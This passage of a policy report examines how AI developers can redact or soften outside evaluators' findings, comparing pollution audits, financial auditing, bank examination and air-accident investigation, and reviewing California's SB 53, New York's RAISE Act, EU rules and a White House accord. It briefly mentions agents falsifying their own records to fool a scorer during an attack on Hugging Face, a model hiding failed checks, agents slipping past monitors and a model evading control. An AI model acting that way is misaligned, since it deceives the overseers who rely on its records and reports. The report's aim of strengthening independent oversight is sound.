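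Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the old system. This estimate depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings, and falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for extreme violations, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. Accurate reports on AI models may likewise change little if nobody acts on moderately bad findings.

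### Applying the Gujarat results to AI

The Gujarat experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depended on one another. For instance, central payment without random assignment would still let a plant shop for a lenient auditor, and back-checks would be a weak incentive if leniency kept bringing in clients. They have some separate evidence for the accuracy bonus, because auditors in the new system reported much more pollution once it began. But they didn't randomise its timing, so something else might have caused the increase. A reform of AI evaluation that copied only the central pool might therefore not achieve the same 80% fall in false reports.

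In the old system, auditors who wanted to keep their clients wrote down acceptable numbers themselves. Plants had no need to edit the reports, so a record of every change they asked for might well have been blank. This is strong evidence that dependence on the inspected company can corrupt a finding before any pre-publication review. METR's admitted restraint towards developers is a much milder version of this, and nothing suggests that METR falsified a measurement.

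Paying evaluators from a central pool would not change METR's position much, because METR depends on developers for access rather than fees. Random assignment is also harder in AI than in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and could close a plant that didn't submit an audit under a court-ordered scheme. Few organisations can assess a frontier model in depth, and most developers choose who gets access.

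Back-checks work best where a second person can repeat the measurement. Gujarat had a fixed limit of 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre, and both teams used the same equipment and procedures. AI evaluators often have no agreed way to measure, as METR's widely varying results for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. A second evaluator could repeat some tests on a released model, but would need the developer's permission to repeat them on an internal one, and couldn't repeat them if the developer had deactivated it.

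Even a successful reform can take years to adopt, and parts of it can be dropped during that time. The Gujarat regulator approved random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012 but did not introduce them until January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development projects. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes the software that now assigns auditors, so that neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a plant.

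India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 are less thorough. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can hire auditors to check their own compliance, and that the rules leave payment to later government guidelines. The rules provide for random selection of auditors, according to Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*. But if an auditor and a government officer disagree, the officer's report prevails, with written reasons and a senior official's approval, and nobody has to publish the audit. Rules meant to limit a company's influence can thus let officials override a finding out of public view.

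### Financial auditors

A US public company writes its own accounts, and an outside auditor gives an opinion on whether they are fair. Managers supply most of the evidence and can argue with the auditor about a judgment. But under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, directors, officers and people acting under their direction may not coerce, manipulate, mislead or fraudulently influence the auditor in order to make the accounts materially misleading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the ban, adopted the detailed rule in 2003 and gave examples of conduct that could violate it, including threatening to cancel other contracts if the auditor objects to the accounts and trying to have a particular partner removed from the audit.

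A company that replaces its auditor must announce the change within four business days. It must also disclose any recent accounting disagreement, resolved or not, that was serious enough that the auditor would have mentioned it in its report if it had stayed unresolved. The company must ask the former auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account, and file that letter publicly. METR's early 2026 pilot, by contrast, allowed participants to leave without public notice.

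Both of these protections could carry over to AI. A threat to withdraw access is recognisable whether the evaluator is studying bioweapons or deception, and a notice that an assessment has ended need not reveal secrets. But a ban would have to cover the loss of access and future work, because a developer can pressure an evaluator without mentioning money.

AI evaluators would find it harder to copy financial auditors, who publish a short opinion and very little of their evidence. Readers accept this partly because accounting standards define what counts as an error, an oversight board can inspect the auditor's files, and investors can sometimes sue. AI evaluators have no settled standards, so readers learn less from their bare verdicts. Competitors also read a company's accounts, but they learn much less from total revenue than they would from the evidence behind an estimate of how quickly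 an AI developer's research is improving.

Auditing hasn't solved the problem of payment either, because the company still pays the auditor, and in the United States a committee of the company's board chooses the auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen supported making companies change auditors regularly, but the 2002 reform didn't require it. They also cite Strobl and Xia's 2011 comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

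Frequent rotation can be a problem where auditors take a long time to learn a client's books. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors may need assignments of more than a year in such cases. The same is probably true of AI evaluators, given that METR needed eleven weeks for its assessment of research at Anthropic.

### Bank examiners

Anthropic has compared METR's embedded team to resident bank examiners, but US bank examiners have much more power. They work for government agencies, and the law entitles them to examine a bank's affairs. Obstructing an examination can be a crime. At the largest banks, teams of examiners monitor the business all year.

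Bank examiners usually discuss their findings with the bank's managers before completing a report. The managers can correct mistakes, and the bank can respond in writing or appeal to the agency against a finding. It can't rewrite the report or stop the agency from completing it. The finished report goes to the bank's directors, who are expected to deal with the problems it identifies. The report remains the agency's property, and the bank generally can't publish it.

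This arrangement largely avoids the conflict between keeping findings secret and giving evidence to the people who have to act. An examiner can describe a weakness in detail without worrying that competitors will read about it, so the agency and the directors don't have to rely on a redacted version. An AI evaluator could do something similar by delivering its full findings to a regulator or a board and letting the developer attach a reply. Transluce's agreement to send its unredacted findings to a board committee at the OpenAI Foundation is partly similar, although that committee is part of the organisation it oversees. A bank supervisor is outside the bank, can order changes, and can compare findings across banks.

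The public gets much less from the arrangement. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's own review, and its customers could not have read them beforehand. Bank supervisors have a particular reason for secrecy, because a harsh report could start a run on a bank that would otherwise have survived. AI developers face no close equivalent to a bank run, so the banking example is a poor argument for keeping an evaluator's general conclusions from the public.

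Even if a company cannot edit findings about itself, the examiner's own superiors may still be able to. Carmen Segarra, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, alleged in a 2013 lawsuit that her superiors pressed her to change a finding about Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy and then fired her. The New York Fed denied wrongdoing, and a judge dismissed the case on legal grounds the following year. Such claims are hard for outsiders to judge when the examination system is confidential.

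### Air accident investigators

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives interested companies a much larger role in its investigations. After a crash, it usually invites the airline, the manufacturers of the aircraft and engines, and often the pilots' union to take part, because their staff know the equipment and procedures. These parties help collect evidence under an NTSB investigator and check the factual record for mistakes. They may not send lawyers or insurers to represent them.

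The parties to an NTSB investigation take no part in the board's analysis. They can propose conclusions in writing, but these go into a public file under the party's name, and the board's members vote on the probable cause. A company that argues its case elsewhere during the investigation can lose access to information. In June 2024, the NTSB stopped sharing investigative information with Boeing after the company gave reporters non-public details about the investigation of a panel that blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, along with its own view of the cause.

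AI evaluators could use the same separation without new technology or settled standards. A developer could correct a failure count that a broken test had inflated, but it could not privately soften the evaluator's judgment of what the remaining failures meant. Facts and judgments can overlap, since whether a model "hid" a failure is partly a factual question. The developer could still dispute that word in a signed comment for readers to weigh.

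In international air accident investigations, the country in charge sends a draft report to other countries with a formal role, such as the one where the aircraft was made. It must then either amend the report to reflect their comments or, if those countries wish, attach the comments. In December 2022, Ethiopia published its final report on the 2019 crash of a Boeing 737 MAX without the NTSB's latest comments. The NTSB published them itself, including its objection that the report included too little about the crew's performance. Readers could then compare the two accounts, which they can't do when a company and an evaluator agree on wording in private.

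The NTSB can't release a cockpit voice recording to the public, but it must publish a transcript of the parts that it, as the investigator, considers relevant to the accident. In the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, OpenAI limited how much of its agents' reasoning the investigators could quote.

Several strengths of the NTSB's system depend on conditions that AI evaluations usually lack. The NTSB can subpoena evidence and set its own scope, whereas OpenAI chose the dates that its investigators could examine. The parties to a crash investigation also tend to have opposing interests. When an airline blames the aircraft, the airline and the manufacturer have reason to challenge each other's accounts. In most AI evaluations, the developer is the only outside party that sees the draft findings and knows the AI system well enough to dispute them.

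Rival manufacturers also read accident reports, and the system is meant to help them avoid the same failure. AI developers could learn from one another's incidents in the same way, so this approach suits an investigation like the one into the Hugging Face attack fairly well. It suits METR's assessment of research at Anthropic less well, because some of the evidence there could have helped a competitor build more capable models. Accident reports also explain accidents that everyone knows have happened, but if a developer blocks a finding before a model's release, the public may not know there was anything to investigate.

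## What laws and official commitments say about redaction and misstatement

Outside evaluators of AI models mostly have only the rights that developers grant them by contract, whereas US bank examiners and accident investigators get their powers from statutes. The AI laws now in force do little to change this. They mainly govern what developers write about their own models. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's will follow on 1 January 2027. The European Union expects developers to show a regulator more than they show the public. In September 2026, six companies also promised the White House that they would use outside auditors, but the promise is voluntary.

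### What developers must publish in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (*Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), known as SB 53, covers anyone who trains a "frontier model", a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

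SB 53 requires large developers to publish and comply with a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. In the invented example, a coding model hid a failed check in 12 of 200 runs. That would worry its customers but doesn't obviously meet this definition, so SB 53 might not require the developer to mention it.

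The framework must describe how the developer approaches using third parties to assess these risks. The law doesn't require the developer to use any, so the developer could apparently write that it relies on its own staff.

A developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. It can put the required information in a system card. A large developer must summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

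This deadline would rule out late model cards like those for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 in 2025. A developer also can't avoid the duty by deciding that its model isn't at the frontier, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1, because the duty depends on the amount of computing power. But developers rarely publish that amount, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether a model without a report needed one.

The law requires large developers to report how far evaluators were involved, but it doesn't expressly require them to report what the evaluators concluded. A developer might argue that it complied by reporting that an outside organisation spent three weeks testing the developer's monitoring, even if that organisation thought the monitoring was poor.

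### California's rules on redactions and misleading statements

A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it as far as those concerns allow, and it must keep the unredacted information for five years. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* codifies this clause.

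SB 53's permitted reasons for redaction don't include embarrassment or commercial sensitivity in general, although the legal definition of a trade secret is broad. Anthropic's footnotes to the five cuts in its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 are roughly the kind of explanation the law calls for. METR disputed Anthropic's claim that one of the passages contained intellectual property. SB 53 has no procedure for settling such a disagreement before publication, and it doesn't require a developer to send the unredacted report to anyone. The requirement to keep the unredacted text for five years is therefore useful mainly after something has gone wrong, when the state's Attorney General could try to obtain it for a lawsuit.

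The rule also has a gap for summaries. Summaries leave things out by design, so a developer that never puts an evaluator's verdict into its summary may not have "redacted" anything, and would then have no duty to explain the omission. METR's criteria for judging Anthropic's redactions had a similar limit.

The ban on false statements partly fills this gap. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. The ban extends beyond the required reports, so it could cover a blog post or an interview. A selective summary could violate it even if every sentence were true.

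However, SB 53's ban may not cover the kind of misstatement that METR found by comparing Anthropic's public and private accounts. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, published after the law took effect, misreported a survey. The error concerned one person's answer, and METR agreed with the report's conclusion anyway, so a court could easily decide that the error was immaterial or an honest mistake. Anthropic's later statement that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research matched its best estimate. The ban seems better suited to companies that deny a serious danger than to those that understate how close a judgment was.

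### Reports to California and protection for employees

A model that a company uses only internally needs no transparency report. Instead, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request. The law lets officials pass incident reports and employees' reports to legislators, the governor and other agencies, but the clause allowing this doesn't mention the internal-use summaries.

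Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days. If they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most kinds of critical incident involve actual injury, death or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, and the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

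It isn't clear that this definition required OpenAI to report the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The agents falsified parts of their own records, which could count as deceiving the developer. But the investigators thought the falsifications were mostly meant to fool an automated scorer, and OpenAI could have argued that such small falsifications didn't show a greater risk of catastrophe. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to implement SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

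SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. Developers also may not use contracts to prevent these reports. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

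Large developers must also offer an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. A report is not shared with any officer or director accused in it. A board that had seen only a softened version of a test result could learn of the suppressed original this way.

The protection doesn't cover telling a journalist, which the signatories of *A Right to Warn* had wanted as a last resort. It may also not cover the people who see a report being rewritten. A safety tester clearly qualifies, but a communications employee told to delete a paragraph probably doesn't. That employee would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected violations to the government.

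SB 53 protects outside evaluators even less, since its protections are for a developer's employees. Anyone may report a critical incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but the law doesn't override an evaluator's nondisclosure agreement. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 made an exception for disclosures required by law, but SB 53 doesn't require evaluators to disclose anything, so the exception wouldn't apply.

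### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports her objection that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

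MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says that the amendments replaced much of the text with California's wording but kept several of New York's own provisions. Legislators originally limited the law to models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, but the final version uses California's definition. According to Davis Polk (2026), large developers will have to publish and follow a risk framework, file disclosures with the state and report safety incidents within 72 hours, instead of California's usual 15 days.

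A developer that already follows SB 53 will therefore have much of the necessary paperwork. Because New York borrowed California's wording, its law is also unclear about what a summary may leave out. But New York can resolve this more easily, because the amended law gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules. The department could, for example, try to require that any summary of an outside evaluation include the evaluator's main conclusion. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power under SB 53. It can adopt rules that accept equivalent federal standards for incident reporting, but it has no general power to specify the details of what developers must publish.

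New York's financial regulator also has long experience examining companies that are reluctant to disclose their problems. That experience may matter more than the size of the fines, which are capped at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law also protects workers who disclose illegal conduct or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It covers some individual contractors as well as employees, so an expert whom a developer hires directly to attack its model might qualify. An evaluator's staff would have a weaker claim because they don't work for the developer.

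### What the European Union's regulator sees

The EU's AI Act (2024) applies to developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever the developers are based. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The developer must also keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request.

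The Act itself requires these developers to publish a summary of the content they used to train the model, but not a safety report. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) adds further commitments. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that hasn't signed must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

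Under the code, a developer gives the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market. In it, the developer explains why it considers the risks acceptable and describes its tests and safeguards. The developer may not redact this version unless national security law requires it to. It can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim report and the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. Officials might then not read the full argument until people are already using the model.

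The public version can be a short summary, which signatories need to publish only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove anything that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, which is broader than California's exception for trade secrets. The summary must still describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level. Unlike SB 53, the code doesn't require the developer to mark each removal and justify it to readers.

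The code is also stricter than SB 53 about outside evaluators. A signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks unless the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or the signatory searched early enough and found nobody qualified. If it found nobody, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. It must give evaluators adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of their tests without permission. The evaluators must agree to protect confidential commercial information.

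The developer must give the AI Office any available reports from these evaluators, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations permit. The evaluators are to keep control over publishing their findings. A contract that let the developer veto the evaluator's report would be hard to reconcile with these terms. But a company could cite the confidentiality agreement it wrote as a reason to withhold the report. The AI Office could then use its powers under the Act to demand the documents, or test the model itself with the help of independent experts.

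As in bank supervision, the regulator reads the full findings in confidence, but here the developer writes the report. Anthropic's answer to METR about training pressure in 2025 was wrong even though it was given privately, and an unredacted report to the AI Office could contain the same kind of mistake.

EU whistleblower law is broader than California's. The Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects employees, former employees, self-employed workers and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. Since 2 August 2026, it has expressly covered breaches of the AI Act. People who break a nondisclosure agreement aren't liable if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach and followed the directive's procedures. They may also go public if the authorities fail to act in time or there is an imminent danger to the public interest. Because the directive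 works through the laws and courts of EU countries, an evaluator's employee in Paris could have good protection, but one in California can't count on it.

The EU's duties for new general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's "Digital Omnibus" proposal of November 2025 mainly sought to give more time to high-risk uses of AI, such as software for screening job applicants, and did not seek to delay these duties or their enforcement.

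### Federal law and the White House Accord

No US federal statute appears to override SB 53, and none comparable to it is in force. President Trump signed an order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the aim as protecting innovation from inconsistent and costly state rules. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so an agency would have to persuade a court that the state law conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution. Congress could also pass a law displacing state rules, as the administration has proposed, but the administration's framework had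 not become law as of July, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

Newsday (2026) reports that a June 2026 order set up a process for federal officials to vet the national security risks of the most advanced AI models for up to a month before release, but that developers can choose whether to take part.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary. Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page document on 29 September 2026. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, developers of frontier models should set up four layers of control:

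1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

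The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

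The administration has since tried to make the promises more concrete. In October, its AI task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. By the end of January, they are to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that still calls the accord nonbinding. The auditors have no set date to finish, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

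Anthropic and OpenAI already work with several outside evaluators, so the December deadline may require little of them. It could require more of a company like xAI, which has disclosed less about such work. But even a company that keeps the promise could choose a friendly auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. As a result, she says, two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Her company sells such audits and would benefit from stricter standards, but the criticism seems right. According to Mascellino, the auditor reports to the board committee, and the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the result.

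General US laws against deception may give such promises some force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which might include a company that falsely advertised a favourable independent audit. Investors can sue over materially misleading statements in the documents a company files to sell shares to the public, which now matters to Anthropic. Neither option gives an evaluator the right to publish what the company removed.

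### One deleted conclusion under each set of rules

Suppose an outside evaluator tests an unreleased model and concludes that the developer's monitoring would probably miss an attempt by the model to escape human control. The developer deletes this conclusion from its public report and releases the model. Both SB 53 and the EU code cover the risk of losing control of a model.

| Rules | Is the deletion lawful? | Who outside the company would learn of it? | Maximum penalty |
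|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Possibly, if the rest of the report isn't misleading | Nobody automatically, except the evaluator | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Not covered until 1 January 2027, then probably much as in California | Nobody before then; afterwards, perhaps the Department of Financial Services if it asks | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and code | Often, if the AI Office gets the full version | The AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
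| White House Accord | Yes, since it isn't a law | Nobody; the board committee should receive the auditor's report | None |

In California, what a developer must disclose about outside testing depends partly on its own framework. If the framework makes outside testing part of the risk assessment, the developer must summarise the results, and a summary that leaves out the main adverse finding would be hard to defend. If the developer arranged the test separately, it may only have to say that an evaluator was involved.

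If the developer replaces the evaluator's conclusion that the monitoring is weak with a claim that it is effective, and cites the outside test as support, the report is probably misleading. The developer could reply that it reasonably disagreed with the evaluator, and this would be more believable if it had written down its reasons before the release. The developer has a better defence if it marks the omission and cites cybersecurity, because details of how to evade the monitoring could help an attacker. It is much harder to see why the conclusion itself would need to stay secret.

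Deleting the conclusion would help the developer less under the EU's rules, because the AI Office should still get the evaluator's report. If the developer also deleted the conclusion from the AI Office's copy, it would break its commitment under the code. It could also be fined under the Act if it gave incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. In either case, customers would be no better informed unless the AI Office acted on the report, for example by ordering the developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

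For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the EU's 3% fine would be $300 million, while California's $1 million penalty per violation would equal about 53 minutes of revenue. California could count several violations, for instance if the developer also broke its own framework, but it would need 300 to match the EU fine. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty under SB 53. For a large company, bad publicity and a demand for internal documents would probably be worse than the penalty.

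SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to developers that are not "large" under the law, but its penalty clause covers only large developers.

### Enforcement so far

California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53. The best-known accusation is about a company's compliance with its own framework, not a redaction. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with high hacking ability. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, because it read the framework as requiring those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. They disagreed about the meaning of a sentence in OpenAI's framework, which OpenAI could change if it published the change and a justification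 within 30 days.

The European Commission doesn't appear to have fined a developer over a general-purpose model either. It has had that power for only four months, and such a case would normally take much longer. New York can't enforce the RAISE Act until January.

The lack of penalties is weak evidence that developers are complying. If a developer left an adverse conclusion out of its system card in March 2026 and treated the omission as a redaction, it would still have the unredacted text, but California would need a reason to ask for it. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on safety incidents, and the Attorney General must publish one on what protected employees have disclosed. Both reports will be anonymised and aggregated, so readers may learn that employees have complained about misleading safety reports, but not which safety reports they complained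 about.

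## Proposals for protecting evaluators' conclusions

No law in force gives an outside evaluator a general right to publish its conclusions about a developer's models. Evaluators, researchers and legislators have proposed remedies ranging from contract terms that evaluators could already demand to a mandatory federal testing programme. Most would take one power away from developers, such as the veto or the choice of evaluator, though developers have good reasons for wanting some of these powers.

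### Why developers want to read reports first

If an evaluator publishes a prompt that gets a model past its biological safeguards, the evaluator can't take it back, and the developer has to fix the weakness before someone exploits it. A publication by Canada's ISED treats maximum transparency as the default but still allows "selective disclosure". UK AISI summarises this as withholding material such as datasets on weapons and hacking, or insights into breaking safeguards. Withholding this material prevents misuse and also keeps tests useful, because a model trained on published test questions can score well without having the ability being tested.

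An evaluator can withhold such material on its own initiative. SecureBio does so in its biological assessments, using a fixed list of dangerous topics and advice from academics, civil society and governments. But an outside evaluator won't always recognise which information is sensitive. For example, it may see no harm in reporting that a company monitors only a sample of its agents' actions, unless it knows that an agent could predict which actions the company samples.

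A company that let outsiders publish its trade secrets freely could suffer commercially and lose legal protection for them. Some of the same details could help rivals build more capable models sooner. Evaluators also make mistakes, and the developer is often the only reader who knows the system well enough to catch them.

Developers can also refuse outside assessments. The Frontier Model Forum says its member firms use them "where appropriate", and a developer that fears the result can decide that one isn't appropriate. Strict publication terms could therefore lead to fewer assessments. The public would learn less, and the developer's own staff might never hear about flaws that an outsider would have found.

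Evaluators that insist on a right to publish may lose access to developers, but this danger is easy to exaggerate. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's early 2026 pilot, which METR says involved more editorial independence than previous assessments. They could leave silently, which must have made agreeing easier. But the developers most likely to refuse over losing a veto are those that expected to use it. Suppose ten developers would admit an evaluator that accepts vetoes, and four of them would block any adverse report. If the evaluator insists on a right to publish and only those four refuse, the public loses no adverse reports. It does lose some if other developers also refuse, perhaps because their lawyers dislike giving up control on principle.

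Most of the reasons for company review support something narrower than a veto:

| Reason for review | Power that would be enough | Power it doesn't justify |
|---|---|---|
| Attack methods and weapons details | Redacting specific passages | Blocking a general verdict |
| Trade secrets | Redacting them, with someone else to settle disputes | Treating everything non-public as secret |
| Factual errors | Commenting on a draft | Approving the wording |
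| Details that would help rivals | Redacting the public text | Keeping the full text from a regulator |
| Developers might refuse access | Whatever terms they insist on | A veto, if the law makes assessment compulsory |

### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Cotra would rather have evaluators work like scientists than check companies' vague safety claims. They would form hypotheses about the risk of losing control of AI, look for evidence and publish as much of it as they could. She expects three benefits:

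- Companies would learn from one another. They find it socially and legally difficult to exchange details in private, so their researchers read competitors' papers, system cards and risk reports, which often contain too little detail to be of practical help.
- Scientists outside the companies could help to set safety standards. A catastrophe would harm them too, but they have much less to gain than the companies' employees from going faster.
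- Readers could tell competent evaluators from overly friendly ones.

The first benefit conflicts with the worry about rivals, because a report that helps a competitor monitor its agents might also help it build better ones. The severity of the conflict depends on the subject. An account of how agents got past a monitor mostly helps other companies with safety, while a figure for how much a training method improved a model mostly helps them with capability. Cotra's argument is therefore more persuasive for incidents and safeguards than for METR's assessment of research at Anthropic. She also accepts that redactions and limited staff make perfect transparency impossible. Her team published an appendix on its methods in the Hugging Face investigation, but not its prompts or code.

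In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that transparency alone can't create justified trust, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and require expertise to interpret. They propose letting auditors read the confidential details and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on, as financial auditors do. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, now works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes independent auditing of AI companies.

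The disagreement depends on whether auditors have standards to audit against. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet written universally accepted criteria detailed enough for auditing frontier AI. Without such criteria, Cotra's objection to bare verdicts is hard to answer, but it will weaken if the field develops good standards.

### Gyges's case against embedded evaluators

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Evaluators have usually tested a model's final version shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from a company's internal use of a model, and they depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model.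 Models may also recognise that they are being tested.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that every frontier company host embedded evaluators, such as METR, and compared them to supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges calls the comparison badly misleading, because a bank can't opt out of supervision, whereas Anthropic can ask METR to leave. Gyges also thinks METR is too small and too close to Anthropic financially. METR accepts free model usage from developers. It also received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the grantmaker gave RAND this money on the understanding that METR would get it, but admits to having no proof.

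Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic gave up its veto over the embedded team's reports. Losing the veto makes it harder for Anthropic to suppress a particular finding, but Anthropic can still end the arrangement. Gyges had asked for enforceable oversight powers that go beyond a right to publish.

Gyges is right that METR doesn't have the staff to supervise Anthropic the way an examiner supervises a bank. METR has about 35 employees, by Gyges's account, and Anthropic has thousands. METR spent nearly 140 working days on its assessment of research at Anthropic. At that rate, two assessments a year at each of five developers would take about 1,400 days, the work of six or seven people at 220 days each. An organisation of METR's size could therefore answer a few large questions about every leading developer, but it couldn't watch any of them continuously. METR has still told the public things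 about Anthropic's monitoring and research that Anthropic had not, so embedded evaluators can be useful even if they can't replace regulators.

### A right to publish conclusions

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, has a voluntary standard called AEF-1. SecureBio, which helped develop the standard, has published its own version of the rules. Under these rules, SecureBio chooses its methods and controls the analysis and the text. It shows developers each report in advance so that they can identify confidential business information for redaction, but they "have no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings." In the invented example, a developer could ask SecureBio to cut confidential details from the 12 transcripts but could not remove the finding that the model hid failed checks.

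Brundage and colleagues propose letting a company correct factual errors, supply evidence the auditor missed and respond to preliminary conclusions. The auditor would document these responses and, where appropriate, include them in the final record and explain how it dealt with them. This would preserve the main benefit of company review while letting readers see what the company argued.

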